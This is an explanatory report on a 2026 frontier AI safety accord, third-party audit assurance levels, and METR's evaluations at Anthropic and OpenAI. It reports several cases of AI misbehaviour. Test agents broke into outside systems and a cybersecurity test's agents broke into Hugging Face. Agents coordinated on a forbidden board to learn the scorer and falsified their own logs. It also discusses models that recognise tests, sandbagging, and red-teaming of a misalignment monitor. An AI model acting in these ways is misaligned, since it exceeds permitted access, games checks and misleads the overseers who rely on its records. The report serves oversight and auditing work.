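The accord of 29 September followed a series of incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four such cases and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

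Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. *Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
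3. *An outside auditor or evaluator* assesses the controls independently.
4. *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

For the third layer, the accord says companies will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

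The word "or" lets companies choose between two different kinds of work. The phrase "as intended" also leaves the criteria to the company, which decides what its controls are for. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the auditors as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is broader than the accord's text. A company's controls can all work as intended while the model is still dangerous in a way that no control was designed to address.

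### Two audits that satisfy the same sentence

Suppose a developer uses a program to monitor its agents during tests and alert staff when one tries to break into an outside system. Two firms could audit this program very differently.

| | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Helped design the monitor | Has no other business with the developer |
| Evidence | Written procedures and 50 alerts | Full logs and 200 break-in attempts, planted without warning the staff |
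| Finding | Staff handled all 50 alerts correctly | The monitor caught 120 of the 200 attempts |
| Report to the board | The control works | The control misses about 40 percent of attempts |

Audit A may be conducted honestly, but it covers only alerts, so it cannot find attempts that the monitor missed. Audit B measures the misses directly. Based on its 200 planted attempts, the monitor's true detection rate is probably between 53 and 67 percent, at least for similar break-ins. The quoted sentence allows either audit. The firm in Audit A is a separate company, so it is independent in ISO/IEC's narrow sense, although its past work makes its impartiality doubtful. If the developer had intended the monitor to catch only half of all attempts, even Audit B's results would show that it operates as intended.

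Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods, independent review of the auditors' work and reports that make clear what the auditor left out. Desai adds that people who test models and people who audit controls have different skills, and neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

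Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Schellman also certified Anthropic's AI management system, so it already has one signatory as a client, and it audits for AIUC-1, which the article praises. Stricter auditor qualifications would probably bring Schellman business. The criticism is still correct, as the accord's sentence on auditors shows.

The accord has no penalties either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials had announced no way to enforce it. By contrast, from 2028 Illinois will be able to fine large developers that skip their yearly audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Supporters can fairly reply that Congress was at an impasse and a voluntary promise was available at once. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*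 (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

Customers may also see little of the results. In the text that Webindia123 reproduces, the auditors report to the board committee and nobody commits to publishing anything, though the signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence. An airline choosing between two models could learn that both developers had hired auditors, but not that one had commissioned Audit A and the other Audit B.

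### What the signatories have done since

The administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on subjects including "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one working group deals with the accord and that a defence official is building a system for developers to report incidents. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

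On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on the first dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
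| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene its board committee for a first compliance review |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* does not add the missing definitions of competence and independence.

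The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Auditors need criteria, but the companies may hire them a month before the companies' minimum standards are due. An auditor hired early could help improve those standards, but it would then be assessing controls against criteria it had helped write. The board committees aim to review compliance by the end of January, but the companies have set no deadline for completing the audits, so the first reviews may take place without an audit report.

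## Outside evaluators of frontier models: access, levels of assurance and accreditation

The White House accord does not specify how thorough an outside audit must be. An auditor who spends three weeks testing one model can establish much less than one who spends a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. Every audit report would state its level so that readers know how much the auditor accepted without checking.

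Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that would perform these audits or already sell related services. They include METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate advanced models, the agent certifier AIUC, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. All could gain business if developers had to commission deeper audits. However, the scale places even the best work evaluators had done by the end of 2025 at the lowest level.

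### The four levels

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the model's internals; logs, computing records and safety documents; staff in several departments | Months | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
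| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the cost figures as very uncertain.

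An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This finding could be true but misleading if the company uses a more capable model internally or later connects the tested model to new tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an *abstraction error* to judge a whole company by the part that was easiest to examine.

An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that customers receive the model the auditor examined, and ask staff whether they followed the release rules. These checks should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a hidden training run.

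The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In December 2025 most evaluators had only the access that any paying customer has. Their assessments were one-off and focused on models, with little attention to how the companies made decisions. The paper lists METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits to reach AAL-1. For that review, Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report.

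### Why the two highest levels are out of reach

To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor has to account for all of the company's computing power. If the company's records explain only 90 percent of what its chips did, the other 10 percent could reflect an accounting error or have gone into a secret model. The auditor therefore needs records that nobody can alter afterwards and a cryptographic link between each training run and the model it produced. AAL-4 would also require hardware attestation of what the chips had run, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering.

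Little of this technology is ready for use at a large AI company. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a secure environment in which the evaluator cannot copy the model and the company cannot see the tests, but only with small systems not in commercial use. *Frontier AI Auditing* tentatively estimated that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Besides funding, AAL-3 would require a company to let auditors paid by someone else examine any system or decision over a period of years. An oversight body would read the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself. No developer has to accept such terms today, and even the Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will assess a developer only against its own framework.

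### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit, has assessed Anthropic with very different amounts of access. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026), it could query the model for ten business days but relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. The following month's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Both assessments are at or near AAL-1.

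The third was much deeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

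METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

This comes close to AAL-2 in length and access, but METR was measuring the pace of research, not whether the company's safeguards work. It could compare what employees said with internal records and test how much its estimate depended on the method. METR's central estimate was that benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less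 tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An auditor at this level has to assume that the company has not deliberately withheld data that would change the answer.

Readers can verify far less than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much is missing. Public data cannot replace the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the internal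 models are included.

The British parliament's business committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was measuring. That reason is weaker when applied to letting a second evaluator or a few cleared officials read the report in confidence. If they reached the same conclusion, the public would not have to rely on METR alone.

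### Is METR independent enough?

An evaluator's independence matters a lot when outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The update, which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October, also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

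Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

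The criticism that METR lacks authority is hard to answer, because it can publish but cannot delay a release or compel anyone to hand over a document. The record gives less support to the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the acceleration study, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, an awkward finding for a company that had just given it access. This one disagreement does not prove that METR would publish a much more damaging one.

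### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a message board they were not supposed to have.

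This material let them establish much of what happened. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could not establish why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way, because the scope OpenAI set left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work, and that this could take weeks or months.

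The evidence also had weaknesses. The data missed a small fraction of the agents' communications, and there was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent under investigation had falsified part of its own record to make it appear that it had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale, but it matters because auditors routinely treat logs as a neutral record of what a system did.

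METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside evaluators again, and that this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who depends on a company for access therefore has some of the same reasons for tact as one who depends on it for fees.

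METR has also tested controls directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks in autumn 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour and found several new weaknesses. An accord auditor could test controls in the same way.

### Shared tools and different results

Two evaluators' results are easier to compare if they run the same test in the same way. UK AISI's Inspect, a free, open-source program released in 2024, makes this practical. A test in Inspect has a *dataset* of tasks, a *solver* that determines how the model tackles them, and a *scorer* that marks the results. In a test of the airline's refund agent, the dataset could be 200 doctored complaint letters, the solver would connect the agent to a simulated payment tool, and the scorer would check whether the agent paid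 a false refund. Inspect also logs each run, so a second laboratory can see the settings and reuse them.

A private laboratory that runs a government institute's published test with the same settings matches it at the level of procedures, which a crosswalk to the NIST framework cannot achieve. But using Inspect does not by itself mean that two laboratories ran the same test, any more than using the same spreadsheet program means that two companies keep the same accounts. Their results can differ for several reasons:

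- *Prompting.* One laboratory gives the model a single sentence of instructions. The other spends a week finding instructions that bring out its best work.
- *Tools.* A model that can run code and read the error messages may solve problems that it fails when it can only write an answer.
- *Computing power.* One laboratory stops the model after ten minutes or one attempt, and the other lets it continue for a day.
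- *Model version.* A government institute may receive a version without safeguards, while a private laboratory tests the public one and records refusals.
- *Scoring.* The laboratories may accept different things as success.

The number of attempts alone can reverse a verdict. If a model has probability *p* of completing a dangerous task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

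1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40 percent in ten attempts and 92 percent in fifty. An evaluator who allows one attempt could therefore honestly report that the model usually fails, while one who allows fifty could report that it almost always succeeds.

ExploitGym shows that a result can depend on what the scorer checks. To pass, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, but did not submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had not implemented that check. If the agents had submitted their flags, a laboratory that checked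 only the flags would have recorded successes that a laboratory reading the transcripts would have recorded as cheating.

Evaluators should publish the settings they used along with their scores. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that requires disclosure of conflicts of interest and bars payment that depends on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that evaluators register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, as researchers do in some sciences.

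If all evaluators had to use identical settings, their results would agree more, but partly because they would all miss the same things. An evaluator could instead report two results, one from a fixed public configuration that others can reproduce and one from its own best attempt to make the model succeed. The airline could use the first to compare products and the second to judge the danger.

### When the model suspects a test

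Matching procedures also can't help if a model behaves differently when tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend.

Suppose an auditor gives an agent built on such a model 300 chances to conceal a mistake from its employer, and it never does. As with the refund agent's 300 clean tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate of concealment is about 1 percent, provided the tests represent real use. But if the model considered in 96 percent of the tests that someone might be evaluating it, only 12 of the clean results come from tests in which it did not. For behaviour without that suspicion, the upper bound is

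1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

So an apparent concealment rate below 1% is compatible with a rate above 20% in situations the model does not identify as possible tests.

That is an upper bound, not an estimate. A model may consider that something might be a test without believing it, or believe it and act no differently. If the model is just as suspicious when it works for real customers, the 300 tests do represent real use. The error could also go the other way, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, in which case even the 12 remaining results are doubtful.

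The problem is worst for certificates about a model's inclinations, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its permissions when nobody is monitoring it. It matters less for simple mistakes, because an agent that wrongly pays a refund after misreading the fare rules will probably misread them in a test as well. Tests of dangerous skills fall in between, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves investigating sandbagging to AAL-2, at which auditors can examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

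Certifiers can partly correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested by building tests from real customer records, comparing its behaviour in cases where it did and did not mention a test, and monitoring it after release. They should not simply limit how often a model may voice suspicion, because a developer could meet that limit by training the model not to mention it. Evaluators would then lose a warning sign without any change in the model's behaviour.

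### Accrediting the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment. Organisations would qualify through their accredited staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Accreditation would help a developer's board, or a state attorney general, recognise a plainly unqualified auditor.

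Accreditation would also reassure developers, who take a risk when they give outsiders access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access at several frontier developers would be an attractive target.

Credentials do not show that an auditor's conclusions are right. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had degrees and state certificates but still reported false readings. The paper therefore also recommends measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and proposes a permanent "auditor of auditors" to check their work.

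The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It could inspect auditors, have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, fine offenders and withdraw their accreditation. The power to repeat audits is the most valuable, because a second team with METR's access to Anthropic could say whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion without publishing that evidence.

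AI companies and governments might try to control a body with that much power. Companies could fill it with sympathetic former employees, and a government could use it to favour its own companies or punish critics. The paper suggests drawing much of the board from outside the AI and auditing industries, funding the body from several sources, and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members. Sharing appointments would make the body harder for any one government to control, but also harder to set up, since the governments would have to agree on its powers. The paper acknowledges that the necessary laws will take time and predicts that pressure from customers, investors and insurers will substitute for them until then.

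The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a lighter remedy, a clearinghouse that would collect evaluation results in a common format. This could reveal when two laboratories disagree about the same model, or when a company publishes only its favourable results. The clearinghouse could start sooner because it would need no power to punish anyone. But it could compare only what evaluators submit, and if Anthropic's redactions applied there too, it would receive METR's conclusion without most of the reasons for it.

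### Who pays, and who is left to do the work

Neither accreditation nor a clearinghouse changes who hires the auditor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets the developer choose its evaluators, and so does the White House accord. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and for AAL-3 it requires that someone other than the developer pay.

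In other fields, auditors often try to get less than 10 or 15 percent of their fees from any one client. This is difficult for frontier auditors because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and did no other work would get about 17 percent of its income from each. The paper suggests that frontier auditing may need a higher limit. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that assigns the auditors, would avoid the problem, but only a law could make every developer contribute.

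METR already works without fees, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At the paper's lowest price, that would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits, though METR has many other plans for the money. Outside funding on this scale solves the problem of fees but does not guarantee access, as the OpenAI investigation showed. An evaluator can safely be blunt only if it has a legal right to return, because otherwise the company can shut it out afterwards.

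Cost is a weak objection to auditing large frontier developers, because even a $1 million audit is a small fraction of their revenue. The company that sells the airline's refund agent could not afford that much, and would have to rely on an audit of the developer whose model it uses.

The shortage of experts is a more serious constraint. Stationing a team the size of METR's at each of the six signatories all year would take only about fifteen people. But they would need to understand how companies train frontier models, and most people who do have worked for those companies, hold their shares or could earn far more by joining them. Excluding them all would leave too few auditors. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose theirs. It also proposes training academics to do some of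 the work.

Liability could further reduce the number of available auditors. An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer, and one lawsuit over a missed danger could ruin the auditor, so auditors may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need examining. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. That protection would need to be broad enough that auditors will take on the most dangerous models, but narrow enough that careless auditors can still be sued.
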